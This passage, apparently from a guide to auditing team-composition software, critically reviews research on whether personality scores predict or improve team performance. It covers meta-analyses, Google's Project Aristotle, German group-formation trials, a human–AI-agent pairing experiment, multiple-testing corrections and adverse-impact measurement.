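Two other problems affect the size of the correlations but don't explain the difference between employees and students. Peeters and colleagues searched only refereed journals, which tend to favour studies that find an effect, but the student studies came from the same journals and still averaged zero. The correction for error is also larger for employees, because it includes an adjustment for range restriction. Before any correction, though, the correlation for agreeableness was already 0.35 among employees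 and 0.01 among students. The correction raises the employee correlation to 0.51, which increases the shared variance from 12% to 26%.

Laboratory and field results also differ for team characteristics other than personality. According to *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), a 2011 meta-analysis by Bell and others found that mixing genders and ethnic groups made no difference to performance in the laboratory but was associated with clearly worse performance in the field. Perhaps tensions take time to develop, or perhaps prejudice affects supervisors' ratings in the field but not laboratory scores. Either explanation could also apply to agreeableness, and existing studies don't settle which is right.

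An auditor should therefore treat the workplace figures as a reason to take the claim seriously, not as a forecast. A vendor who quotes 0.51 should be able to say when employees answered the questionnaire, who rated the teams, and whether the link also holds for results that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### How small studies produce findings

The vendor should also say how many links between personality and performance it tested. *How Personality and Communication Patterns Affect Online ad-hoc Teams Under Pressure* compares winning and losing online teams on each of the five traits. Researchers have no agreed way to turn members' scores into a team score, so the paper uses the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, which makes 20 comparisons. The one statistically significant difference was a higher minimum openness in the winning teams.

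A comparison usually counts as significant if a difference that large would turn up by luck less than 5% of the time. With 20 comparisons and no real differences, luck would produce about one significant result. The chance of at least one would be 64% if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap, so the true chance is somewhat different. The losing teams had a slightly higher mean conscientiousness than the winners, but the difference was not significant.

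The paper reports all 20 comparisons, so readers can judge the results. If a vendor's brochure reported only the comparison about openness, it would look like solid evidence. An auditor can guard against such selective reporting by asking for every trait, team score and outcome the vendor examined, including those for which it found no relationship.

### Does a mix of personalities help?

Many tools are marketed as building "balanced" or "complementary" teams, which implies that variety improves results. This is plausible because people who differ may bring more ideas and be less likely to share a blind spot, but they may also find it harder to communicate, trust each other or agree on what counts as finished.

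Wallrich and colleagues made the largest attempt to settle the question, with 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They searched in 13 languages to avoid relying only on studies published in English. Their article is a registered report, which means they submitted their plan before they had the results, so they had less freedom to pick the analysis with the most attractive answer.

With enough data, even a correlation of 0.02 becomes statistically significant, though it is too small to matter in practice. Wallrich and colleagues therefore decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1, or 1% of the variance, would be too small to matter, and used equivalence tests to test whether the true value was below that threshold. They divided diversity into three kinds: demographic (such as age or nationality), job-related (such as department or years of service) and cognitive (such as personality,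 values or level of education). For all three, the average correlation with performance was positive and statistically significant, but below 0.1. The main results held up when they checked for publication bias.

The links were somewhat more positive when the work was complex or required creativity, and in cultures with less collectivism and less deference to authority. Even under these conditions, Wallrich and colleagues found few cases in which the link was large enough to matter. How long a team had been together and how much its members depended on each other made no substantial difference. This counts slightly against the defenders' explanation of the student results, which relies on those two factors, although the finding concerns diversity and not the team mean.

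Research on personality diversity alone is no more encouraging than research on "cognitive diversity", which lumps personality together with education. An average across that broader category could be close to zero because differences in conscientiousness hurt a team while differences in expertise help it. Among the earlier meta-analyses, Wallrich and colleagues list one from 2021 by Triana and others, which covered 94 studies of diversity in personality, values and culture and found a correlation with performance of −0.01. Peeters and colleagues looked at each trait separately and found either no link or a negative one. A company that wants variety of personality for its own sake can have it with little risk to its results, but the evidence doesn't support paying for it as a way to improve them.

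Wallrich and colleagues point out that the moral and legal case for employers giving everyone equal opportunities doesn't depend on diverse teams performing better.

### Better at predicting how a team works than what it delivers

Team performance can mean either a team's behaviour, such as sharing information and helping each other, or its results. Personality is more strongly linked to behaviour. *The Team Personality–Team Performance Relationship Revisited* (Prewett, Walvoord and colleagues, 2009) analysed the two separately and found that conscientiousness and agreeableness benefited mainly team behaviours.

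In the doctoral thesis *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, Qu (2024) reached a similar result with newer studies. All five traits had positive but relatively small links with a team's output. The links with how members felt and worked together were more varied. More agreeable teams had more trust and less conflict, and more conscientious teams coordinated better. A team's average levels of agreeableness, emotional stability and extraversion were important for satisfaction.

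The meta-analysis by Triana and others shows the same pattern. Teams with more diverse personalities, values and cultures had slightly more conflict (0.14) and slightly worse teamwork (−0.13), but did not differ in performance.

This pattern makes sense because a trait affects results through several steps, and other factors intervene at each one. An agreeable team may argue less, and that may save some time, but the team may or may not use the time to do better work. The pattern is also one more reason not to accept a vendor's evidence about satisfaction or cohesion as evidence about productivity.

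The best predictor in Qu's analysis was cognitive ability, which intelligence tests measure. It had the most robust relationship with output whether Qu used the team's mean, highest or lowest score. Bell likewise found that the highest and lowest cognitive ability scores predicted performance in the laboratory, where personality did not. A company that wants to show that personality scores predict its teams' success should therefore check whether they improve on predictions from what it already knows about people's ability and skills.

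Qu advises organisations to stop trying to compose better-performing teams, which is often impractical, and to develop the teams they have. A team with little trust needs different help from one with poor coordination, and personality scores might suggest which problem to look for. This is a much more modest use of the scores than assigning people to projects, and it does less harm when they are wrong.

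### It depends on the work

Prewett and colleagues also compared teams whose members often exchange work with teams whose members seldom do, such as five sales representatives who each look after their own customers. A team's lowest personality score and the variability of its scores were related to performance only where members exchanged work often. One careless person can spoil everyone's work in a team that assembles a product together, but a careless sales representative mostly loses their own sales.

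A tool that applies the same formula to every project does not account for differences in the work. The auditor can ask whether the vendor's studies covered the client's kind of work and whether the software has the manager specify how tasks will pass between members.

The length and nature of the task also seem to matter. *Emotional Intelligence and the Big Five as Predictors of Students' Performance* cites a systematic review of collaborative problem solving, in which conscientiousness helped most in long projects that demanded perseverance from everyone, such as complex reports. Openness helped teams come up with innovative solutions.

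Some links between personality and team performance may also be curved. A team without any extraverts may sit in silence, while a team with five may compete to speak. Barry and Stewart studied 61 student teams and found that those with an intermediate level of extraversion did best. A correlation can't detect this pattern, because it measures only how well a straight line fits. If teams with a low, medium and high level of extraversion scored 5, 8 and 5, the correlation would be zero even though extraversion made a large difference. Peeters and colleagues included Barry and Stewart's teams in their meta-analysis but could not test for curves, so their correlation of 0.04 for extraversion doesn't rule one out.

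A curved relationship between team personality and performance would give vendors a possible defence, since a tool could aim for the middle. But the vendor has to say where performance peaks and show that the peak stays in the same place in a second set of teams.

Traits may also work in combination. Cangialosi and Odoardi (2025), in *Team Personality Composition*, studied 307 employees in 82 teams at three Italian organisations. They used a method that looks for combinations of characteristics that go with an outcome, instead of testing one trait at a time. Three combinations went with high levels of innovation:

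- high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion
- high openness and extraversion with low agreeableness
- high openness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

Agreeableness is high in one of these recipes and low in another, so a tool that always rewards it would reject some of the innovative teams. Openness appears in all three, and Cangialosi and Odoardi identify it as a necessary condition. Peeters and colleagues, however, found almost no link between openness and performance. Both results could be true because innovation is only one kind of performance.

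The recipes are more useful as ideas for further research than as settings for software. Five traits that can each be high or low make 32 combinations, so 82 teams provide an average of fewer than three teams per combination. The teams also already existed, so working in an innovative team might have led people to describe themselves as open to new ideas.

### Google's search for the perfect team

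Google's *Understand team effectiveness* describes Project Aristotle, the best-known corporate study. The researchers chose 180 teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales, with a mix of high and low performers. They first looked for objective measures of effectiveness but found flaws in all of them. For instance, more lines of code aren't necessarily better, and a team that fixes many bugs may have created many. They settled on four measures: ratings by executives, team leaders and team members, and sales compared with the quarterly target.

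Google then ran over 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables, including survey questions based on the Big Five. A factor counted only if it affected more than one measure of effectiveness, turned up in different kinds of teams and was consistently significant. Google concluded that who was on a team mattered less than how its members worked together. The most important factor was psychological safety, meaning that people feel able to admit a mistake or suggest an idea without being humiliated. Dependability came next, followed by clear roles and goals, and a sense that the work had meaning and impact.

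Extraversion had no significant connection to team effectiveness. Neither did seniority, team size, sitting in the same office or, more surprisingly, the individual performance of the team's members.

This study, which is popular with critics of personality testing, leaves open whether personality affects team performance. Google published a list of variables that mattered and a list of variables that made no difference. Extraversion is on the second list, and the other four Big Five traits are on neither. Google gives no correlations, so readers can't tell how close any trait came to mattering. With 180 teams, a single test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, and a smaller chance of detecting a weaker one. The study could easily have missed correlations of the size that Peeters and colleagues found for conscientiousness, and would almost certainly have missed one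 of 0.04 for extraversion.

Dependability also sounds a lot like conscientious behavior. Google defines it as members reliably completing good work on time, and suggests that teams improve it partly by discussing research on conscientiousness. Unlike a personality trait, though, dependability is something a manager can change without replacing anyone, through clearer responsibilities and better planning.

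The finding about psychological safety also has weaknesses. Members reported how safe they felt, and their opinion was also one of the four measures of effectiveness. Google partly avoided this circularity by requiring each factor to affect several measures. But the study still can't show which came first, because a team may feel safer as a result of doing well.

Google warns that variables that made no difference there may be important elsewhere. It gives team size as an example, since a lot of other research favours teams of fewer than ten. Because Google hires so selectively, its employees may also vary too little in some characteristics for the effects to show. The study is decent evidence that a large employer with plenty of data looked for a winning mix of people and didn't find one, but, like a vendor's case study, it doesn't establish a universal law.

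### People who make their teams better

In all the workplace studies so far, nobody knows whether the members made the team good or the team made the members look good. Weidmann and Deming (2021) avoided this problem in *Team Players* by moving people between teams at random.

The researchers recruited participants through a laboratory at Harvard. Each person first worked alone on three kinds of task: memorising words, pictures and stories, solving visual puzzles, and finding the highest value of a hidden mathematical function. The visual puzzles came from a standard intelligence test, so the researchers also used them to measure intelligence. Participants then took a personality questionnaire and a shortened version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which they looked at photographs of eyes and chose which of four words best described the emotion. An average of 11 days later, they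 came to the laboratory and did similar tasks in groups of three. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except that each group had one member from the top, middle and bottom third in skill. The final analysis covered 255 people in 343 groups, and most people worked in four groups.

Weidmann and Deming predicted each group's result from its members' individual skills and measured how far the group finished above or below the prediction. They then averaged these differences for each person. If Hana's four groups finish 6 points above their predictions, 2 above, 5 above and 1 below, her average is 3 points above. Because the predictions already account for Hana's skill and her teammates change from group to group, a positive average suggests that she helps her teammates in some way.

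Some people did have such an effect. Someone one standard deviation above average on this index raised their group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 60% as much as the same difference in task skill did. When the researchers simulated random groupings in which no one had such an effect, a result this large appeared only about 3% of the time.

Scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion on the personality questionnaire were unrelated to the index. Groups' average scores on these traits did not predict group performance either, which is a direct test of the claim that composition tools depend on. Age, gender, education and ethnicity also made no difference. Intelligence helped groups, but only because intelligent people were better at the tasks.

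The Eyes Test predicted who was a good team player, but the correlation was only 0.17. The test therefore explains about 3% of the variance, which is too little to pick individuals reliably. Giving it to employees is also risky, because autism researchers designed it to detect difficulties in understanding other people's minds.

Part of the benefit seems to come from effort. In the memory task, most groups gave each member different material to learn, so teammates could not help one another remember it. People still remembered more when their teammates had higher scores on the Eyes Test. In the visual puzzles, 6% of groups with a good team player finished early, compared with 12% of other groups. Finishing early usually meant that a group had given up too soon. More conscientious groups were also less likely to finish early, but their overall results were no better.

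Random assignment makes this the strongest study of the subject, but the researchers never measured openness or neuroticism, so the article's claim that team players don't differ in personality is untested for those traits. They could also have missed a weak link with the traits they did measure, because with 255 people a correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.12, and four groups per person give only a rough estimate of anyone's effect. When 85 groups tried a new task, decoding letters into numbers, those with better team players did somewhat better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

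It was also a laboratory study. In 95% of the groups, the three members did not know each other outside the experiment, and they worked together only briefly. Bell would have predicted negligible links with personality under those conditions, so a defender of composition tools can still argue that agreeableness matters when people work on the same project for three years.

Even so, Weidmann and Deming argue that to find people who improve a team, employers have to watch how those people's teams perform, because tests taken individually miss much of what they contribute. A company that already moves staff between projects could start by recording who worked on each project and how it turned out. This would be slow, because the estimates of each person's contribution were still noisy after four groups, and an employee on six-month projects would need two years to work in that many.

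## Does composing teams by personality improve them?

Even if every correlation between team personality and performance is real, a company may gain nothing by regrouping its staff. Any gain depends on which team score affects performance. It cannot come from the team mean, because moving the same people between teams raises one team's mean only by lowering another's.

### What regrouping can change

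Take four people who score 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a trait and have to work in pairs. There are three ways to divide them:

| Pairs | Team means | Average of the means | Sum of the minimums | Sum of the maximums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (4, 5) | 1.5 and 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 4) and (2, 5) | 2.5 and 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 4) | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The average of the means is 3 in every row because regrouping people doesn't change their total score. With k teams of n people, each team's mean is its members' total score divided by n, so the k means always add up to the whole workforce's total score divided by n. Suppose each team's performance equals a constant, a, plus b times its mean. The company's performance is then k × a + b × (total score ÷ n), and the software can't change any of these terms. The strong workplace correlation for mean agreeableness, 0.51, is therefore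 no reason to regroup anyone.

The minimums do change. The lowest scorer sets the minimum of whichever team they join, however high their teammates score, so the total of the minimums is highest when those teammates are the next-lowest scorers. Pairing like with like gives minimums of 1 and 4, which total 5 instead of 3. It also gives the least spread within teams, so the findings on minimum agreeableness and on its variability both favour sorting.

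Many tools aim for balance instead. That can make sense if a team needs only one extravert to get a discussion going, because spreading the extraverts out raises the sum of the two teams' highest scores from 7 to 9. Balance could also help if teams do best at a medium level of extraversion, as Barry and Stewart found among students. Two teams with a mean of 3 would then do better than one at 1.5 and one at 4.5. A vendor of balanced teams needs evidence of an effect like these, which a correlation between the team mean and performance does not provide.

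Sorting employees into teams with similar levels of conscientiousness could improve performance noticeably. Peeters and colleagues observed a correlation of −0.17 between variability in conscientiousness and team performance. Suppose this link is entirely causal, and a company sorts forty employees, whose scores follow a bell curve, into eight teams of similar people. In random teams of five, the spread within a team averages 0.94 of the standard deviation across all staff, and it varies from team to team by about 0.34. Sorting cuts the average spread to about 0.18. This drop of 0.76 is 2.2 times the usual variation between teams, so the average team's performance should rise by 2.2 × 0.17, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of team performance is worth €50,000 a year, the average gain would be about €19,000 per team.

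This calculation is weak because it assumes that a linear relationship holds far beyond the data. Random grouping almost never produces teams as uniform as these, so nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far out. The company also can't get the same gain for every trait, because sorting people by conscientiousness leaves the mix of agreeableness in each team close to random.

The rule about the mean has exceptions. One is when teams differ in size. If one of the four people works alone and the other three work together, giving the solo job to the person who scores 5 produces means of 5 and 2.33, while giving it to the person who scores 1 produces means of 1 and 3.67. Another is when one project matters more. If it is worth twice as much as the other, assigning it to the people who score 4 and 5 gives 2 × 4.5 + 1.5 = 10.5, compared with 9 for two balanced teams. The same logic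 applies if a trait matters more for one project, as openness might for designing a new product. This is probably the best argument for using personality scores with a fixed workforce, but the vendor needs separate evidence for each kind of work. Hiring is the most obvious exception, since it changes the total.

### Better than a bad mix

An experiment can show whether any of these possible gains are real only if it compares the tool's teams with teams the company might otherwise have had. *Personality matters*, a crowd-work experiment by Lykourentzou and colleagues, shows why. Its balanced teams performed significantly better on a joint task and had less conflict than teams with a surplus of leader types.

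Vendors can fairly cite this experiment as evidence that composition matters. But the researchers deliberately gave the comparison teams too many leaders, so the result may show only that a bad mix does harm. Suppose a quarter of a company's staff are leader types and trouble starts when a team of five has at least three of them. About one random team in ten would have that many. A tool that prevented such teams would help only that tenth, so its average benefit would be a small fraction of the gap in the experiment. The size of that gap is also very uncertain, because the experiment had only 14 teams.

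### Five German trials that disagree

Researchers have tested GroupAL, the algorithm behind the MoodlePeers plugin, in a series of experiments with students. They used it to form some groups whose members were alike in a trait and others whose members differed in it. In the first experiment, *Who is the Perfect Match?*, Bellhäuser, Konert and colleagues (2018) found that mixing students by either extraversion or conscientiousness improved both satisfaction and performance.

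The next trial directly tested the plugin's preset for project groups, which mixes people with different levels of extraversion but similar levels of conscientiousness. Müller, Bellhäuser and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Group Formation on Student Satisfaction and Performance*, predicted that each of these choices would help. The trial took place in a voluntary four-week online mathematics course for people about to start at a technical university. Of 751 participants, 372 ended up in 124 groups of three. GroupAL randomly assigned participants to four conditions, one for each combination of alike and mixed on the two traits, and then formed groups within each condition. Each week the groups received a joint assignment, such as working out how to fold a sheet of A4 paper into an open box with the largest possible volume.

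Neither trait had a significant main effect, so groups that were alike on a trait did not differ reliably from groups that were mixed on it. In some cases, the effect of one trait seemed to depend on the other. In one analysis, satisfaction was highest in groups that were mixed on both traits and lowest in groups that followed the preset.

That result would count against the plugin, but a better analysis makes it much less certain. The analysis appears in *How to Form Groups?* (Müller, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes four of the five trials. Preset groups were 0.35 points less satisfied than fully mixed groups, with a standard error of 0.21. (The standard error measures how far luck typically shifts an estimate, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant.) Preset groups reported slightly more communication, by 0.32 with a standard error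 of 0.16, and their homework scores were practically the same. The trial showed no clear sign of the gain expected from the correlation for conscientiousness, but it was too imprecise to rule that gain out.

A year later the researchers repeated the design with extraversion and prior knowledge of mathematics. They assigned 375 students to 125 groups, although the abstract of *Group formation based on extraversion and prior knowledge* (2024) gives 355 students in 82 groups. Again, neither characteristic had a significant main effect on satisfaction, homework or how long groups kept handing in work.

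The earlier trials used online courses, but in the last two, students met face to face in classrooms for a whole term. Müller, Röpke and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating group formation*, studied 180 student teachers in 60 groups. Mueller, Goeddeke and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment on extraversion distribution in groups through a group formation algorithm*, studied 114 business and education students in 38 groups. The researchers in both trials expected mixed groups to do better because they thought extraverts would lead and others would follow, but they found signs of the opposite.

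| Trial | Students and groups | Alike or mixed in extraversion? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | not given in the abstract | mixed groups more satisfied, with better performance |
| Online course, extraversion and conscientiousness | 372 in 124 | no significant main effect |
| Online course, extraversion and prior knowledge | 375 in 125 | no significant main effect |
| Seminars for student teachers | 180 in 60 | alike groups more satisfied in one of two models, no difference in performance |
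| Business and education courses | 114 in 38 | alike groups more active, with better marks in some models, no difference in satisfaction |

These results favoured mixing extraverts and introverts in 2018 and separating them in 2024. Of the two trials that favour groups with similar personalities, one found an effect on satisfaction but not on performance, and the other found the reverse.

Their evidence is also weaker than the abstracts suggest. Among the student teachers, groups of similar students scored 0.38 points higher on a six-point satisfaction scale in one model (standard error 0.19) and 0.31 higher in another (standard error 0.22). Only the first difference is statistically significant, and the second model fits the data slightly better. The satisfaction questions mainly asked whether students had learned more in the group than they would have alone, which is not quite the same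 as whether they liked their teammates.

In the trial with 114 students, mixed groups scored 7.9 points out of 100 lower than alike groups (standard error 2.6). But in a model that fits the marks much better, the gap is 5.1 points (standard error 4.8), which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the difference came from the second of three assignments, on which alike groups averaged 11 points higher. They averaged 2 points higher on the first and 1 point lower on the third.

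Students in the alike groups already liked teamwork more before the trial. Controlling for this did not remove the differences in marks and participation, so it probably doesn't fully explain them. Still, the imbalance shows that random assignment can leave 38 groups noticeably unequal.

### Missing students and shared marks

Dropout was a serious problem in the online courses, which were voluntary and ungraded. In the trial with 375 students, the published statistics imply that the analysis of satisfaction included only 76. If members of badly matched groups dropped out sooner, the remaining students would make bad matches look better than they were. Dropout can therefore hide a real effect or create a false one, even with random assignment. Students needed to complete the courses in both classroom trials, and Mueller and colleagues report very little dropout in theirs.

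Studies can also overstate their evidence by counting each student separately. When three students hand in one piece of homework, they share one mark, so 372 students supply only 124 independent marks. Treating all 372 as independent makes chance differences look like effects. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating how much of the variation lies between groups and how much between individuals within a group.

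The one significant result in the trial with 375 students was that particular combinations of extraversion and prior knowledge kept groups handing in work for longer. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time if composition made no difference. But the calculation treated 239 students as independent, even though the group a student belonged to accounted for 60% of the variation in this outcome. A standard adjustment for groups of three raises the p-value to roughly 0.17, which is well short of significance.

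In the researchers' multilevel models, only the individual student's conscientiousness significantly predicted better homework and longer-lasting groups. If conscientious students do better in whichever group they join, regrouping them brings no overall gain.

### Random, designed and self-chosen groups

The four later trials compared alike groups with mixed groups, but none compared either kind with randomly formed groups. Müller says the second online trial left out random groups on purpose because it was meant to compare two ways of distributing characteristics. That comparison is scientifically reasonable, but it isn't enough for a school deciding whether to install the plugin, because alike groups could do better than mixed groups and still do no better than random ones.

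An earlier evaluation of MoodlePeers did include random groups, again in a four-week online mathematics course. The plugin's groups handed in more and better homework than the random groups and were more satisfied. This is the most favourable result in the series, and it uses the kind of comparison a buyer needs. But the plugin had also matched students on motivation and prior knowledge, and Müller notes that nobody could work out how much each criterion contributed. Motivation alone might explain the result, since a student who wants to finish the course will do better with two others who also want to.

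In *Personality-based Group Formation*, Mujkanovic and Bollin (2019) report better outcomes in software engineering education from forming groups by both personality type and skills. An auditor should ask how the groups would have done if the tool had used skills alone.

People can also choose their own teams, which costs nothing and requires no personal data. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which groups formed by an algorithm using personality traits outperformed groups that students had chosen themselves. But random teams can also outperform self-chosen ones. In two field experiments with teams of two, reported in *When, and why, do teams benefit from self-selection?*, Fischer, Rilke and Yurtoglu (2023) found that random teams did better when the task allowed one person to do most of the work, while self-chosen teams did better when both had to contribute more equally.

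The example with four people suggests why. Students who choose their own partners end up with people of similar ability, like the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 5). Mixed pairs have the advantage when one person can carry the team, because only the higher ability counts, while similar pairs have it when both must contribute, because the lower ability counts. The researchers studied ability, not personality, but their result is a reason to doubt any single formula sold for every task.

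The most sobering experiment also concerns ability. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) tried to raise the grades of the weakest first-year students at the United States Air Force Academy. They had far better data than most vendors have. The academy had assigned earlier students to peer groups at random, so the researchers could estimate how classmates affected each other without similar people choosing each other and distorting the results. These estimates suggested that weak students would benefit from groups with many strong students. The researchers used an algorithm to design such groups for half of the new students, and the academy assigned the other half at random.

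The weakest students in the designed groups got worse grades than those in the random groups. Students of middling ability, whom the design had left together, did better. The researchers found that weak and strong students in the designed groups had avoided each other and formed separate circles of friends and study partners. The earlier random groups had seldom contained so many weak and strong students and so few in between, so the researchers could not have predicted this result from the earlier data.

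A composition tool runs the same risk whenever it builds teams unlike those in its data, and a better search may produce more unusual teams. An employer has more control than a college over who works with whom, since colleagues on a project can't pick other partners, but they can still divide the work so that they rarely talk to each other. The academy's researchers discovered the harm only because they had kept a randomly assigned comparison group.

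### Pairing people with AI agents

A fixed workforce has only so many conscientious employees, but if one partner is software, a company can give every employee a conscientious AI agent, or give each a different agent. The experiment by Ju and Aral is therefore interesting even to someone who doubts that regrouping people can achieve much.

Each of the 1,258 participants answered ten personality questions, then spent 40 minutes working with an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only the human could submit an advertisement. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI. Prompts set each of the agent's five traits high or low at random, giving 32 possible personalities.

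The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements. Other people rated each advertisement's text, its image and how likely they were to click on it, all on seven-point scales. Ju and Aral also ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Few studies of personality in teams measure an outcome that depends so little on the participants' own opinions.

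Five human traits and five agent traits make 25 combinations, such as an extraverted human with a conscientious agent. For each, the researchers tested whether the effect of the agent's trait depended on the human's trait. The outcomes were six aspects of teamwork, three ratings of quality, the number of advertisements and four measures of success on X.

The November 2025 version of Ju and Aral's paper reported many effects. For example, when their agent was neurotic, agreeable people rated teamwork higher and conscientious people rated it lower. In the April 2026 version, Ju and Aral corrected for the number of tests, and no individual effect on teamwork remained statistically significant.

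### Why the effects disappeared

Testing the 25 combinations against six aspects of teamwork takes 150 tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone should produce seven or eight significant results, and the November version reports 20. Testing the same combinations against the three ratings of quality takes 75 tests. Chance should produce about four significant results there, and the November version reports 15.

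The counts of 20 and 15 are well above what luck should produce, but the tests overlap. Someone who enjoyed the session will probably rate communication, support and effort all highly, so one chance difference can show up as several significant results. The excess suggests that some effects may be real, but it doesn't show which combinations produce them, and a company would need to know that to match agents to employees.

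The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 25 tests, a p-value has to be 0.002 or less. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real effects. Ju and Aral used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.002, the second with 0.004, the third with 0.006 and so on. It then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit and accepts that result and all those above it. Suppose that five of 25 tests have p-values below 0.05:

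| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.004 | yes |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.006 | no |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.008 | no |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.010 | no |

Without a correction, the researcher would report five discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps two of them and Bonferroni's keeps one. In the long run, no more than about 5% of the discoveries that Benjamini–Hochberg keeps should be false.

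Which results stay significant also depends on how researchers group the tests into families, each of which is corrected separately. On X, neurotic people paired with neurotic agents produced advertisements with a higher click rate, even among advertisements rated equal in quality. The p-value was 0.036 after a correction for the 25 tests of click rates. Ju and Aral corrected separately for click rates, cost per click and two measures of how people read the report. One correction for all 100 tests could have raised the p-value to as much as 0.14. No single family size is right, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

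### Negative effects can still be useful

In the April version, the three strongest effects on quality are all negative. Advertisements were worse when extraverted people worked with conscientious agents, conscientious people with agreeable agents, and neurotic people with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral conclude that some combinations create friction and that matching personalities has no universal benefit.

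Critics shouldn't read too much into the negative effects. The researchers compared agents high in a trait with agents low in it, so if conscientious people do worse with agreeable agents, they do better with disagreeable ones. A company could use that result to decide which agents to pair with which people.

A bigger difficulty is that an interaction doesn't show which agent is best for anyone. Suppose that, on the seven-point scale, a conscientious agent changes quality by these amounts:

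| | Least extraverted people | Most extraverted people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Case B | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The interaction is −0.4 in both cases. In case A, the company should give conscientious agents to introverts and a different kind to extraverts. In case B, it should give everyone a conscientious agent, and matching by personality would make the extraverts' work worse. To choose between these policies, the company needs to know the total effect for introverts and for extraverts, not only the difference between the two effects.

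The agents also expressed their assigned personalities only weakly. Ju and Aral checked the agents' messages for signs of each trait, such as exclamation marks for extraversion and asking permission for agreeableness. The high and low versions differed in the expected direction, but only by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen high agent would show more of the trait than a randomly chosen low one only 53% to 55% of the time. Stronger personalities might have larger effects. The prompts may also have changed something other than the traits they name. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they induced styles of behaviour, not psychological traits, and that the exact effects probably depend on the model.

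### What would test a matching policy

Ju and Aral say a good next step would be to replicate a few combinations chosen and registered in advance. A vendor that cites their experiment should be able to produce such a replication for the model and kind of work it sells, because making advertisements for 40 minutes may have little in common with writing software for a year.

The researchers could first run a simpler check on their existing data. They could use half of the participants to devise a rule, such as "give extraverts an agent low in conscientiousness", and test it on the other half. Because each agent's traits were assigned at random, about half of those remaining participants would already have the agent that the rule recommends, and the researchers could compare them with the rest. A rule that specifies all five traits would be much harder to check, since only about one person in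 32, or about 20 in a sample of 629, would have exactly the right agent.

If the rule passed, a trial could randomly assign people to three conditions:

- the agent that the rule picks for them
- the one agent that works best on average, the same for everyone
- an agent with a random personality.

The second condition matters most because if everyone does equally well with the same agent, the company has no reason to collect personality scores. Everyone should also hear the same explanation of how they got their agent, because in Woods's experiment people became more generous once they knew that personality had determined their group.

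A trial of human teams needs the same kind of comparison, but every person the tool puts in one team is unavailable to the others, so a company can't judge the tool by a few showcase teams. It has to randomise whole sites, departments or rounds of projects, let the tool form all the teams in some of them, and include every team in the results, even those made up of whoever was left.

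## Testing whether some groups lose out

In a trial, a tool's teams can do better on average even though some people do worse. At the Air Force Academy, the designed groups helped students of middling ability and harmed the weakest. An auditor who looks only at the average won't notice if the people who do worse are mostly of one sex, age group or ethnic group, or mostly have disabilities.

### How people lose when nobody is rejected

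Most research on unfair personality tests concerns hiring, where a low score can keep someone from getting the job. A composition tool gives everyone a place, but the places aren't equally good. One of the company's eight projects may have an important client and lead to promotions, while another maintains a product that the company is about to drop. One member of each team leads it and another takes the minutes. Someone on a weak team may also get a poor appraisal for results they could do little about.

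The software's search method can make this worse. If it fills the teams one after another, the last team gets whoever is left, and because the scores stay on file, the same people may be left over every time. Suppose the company assigns its eight projects four times. If it drew lots, each employee would have a 0.7% chance of landing on the least popular project three or more times. A tool that reuses the same scores and formula could send the same five people there all four times.

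Some employees can lose out even when teams are balanced. Suppose only 8 of the 40 employees are women. SynTeam's gender term, the sine of π times the share of women in a team, totals 4.7 across the eight teams if each has one woman, but only 3.8 if four teams have two each. The formula therefore favours making every woman the only one in her team. Some of the women may not mind, but the company should ask them.

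Published tests of whether team-composition tools have an adverse impact are hard to find. Two American cases show how other software can harm existing employees. *Employment Law Update* (2026), from the law firm Whiteford, describes Marlo Spaeth, who has Down syndrome and had worked at Walmart for 16 years when a scheduling system moved her hours by 90 minutes. She could not adapt and asked for her old schedule back. Walmart refused and fired her, and a jury later found against the company.

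The other case rests on allegations. According to Law and the Workplace, a deaf and Indigenous employee of the software company Intuit applied for a promotion and had to take a video interview scored by HireVue's software. Parts of the interview allegedly lacked subtitles, and Intuit allegedly refused to provide human captioning. The employee was not promoted. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) alleges that the software works worse for deaf and non-white applicants. A team-composition tool that infers personality from video could have the same fault.

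### Decide what to count before counting

In hiring, the favourable outcome is usually obvious. In team assignment, the auditor has to choose it, and there are several candidates:

| Possible loss | What to count in each group |
|---|---|
| Valued projects | the share who get a project from a list agreed in advance |
| Leading roles | the share who lead a team |
| Weak teams | the share placed in the bottom quarter of teams, judged by skills or past results |
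| Being left over | the share who get the least popular project more than once |
| Isolation | the share who are the only member of their group in a team |

The same teams can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose the company has 20 women and 20 men. The three best projects have 15 places, which go to 8 women and 7 men. Of the 8 team leaders, 2 are women and 6 are men. A vendor who picked the measure after seeing these results could report that women did slightly better than men, while a critic could report that men were three times as likely to lead.

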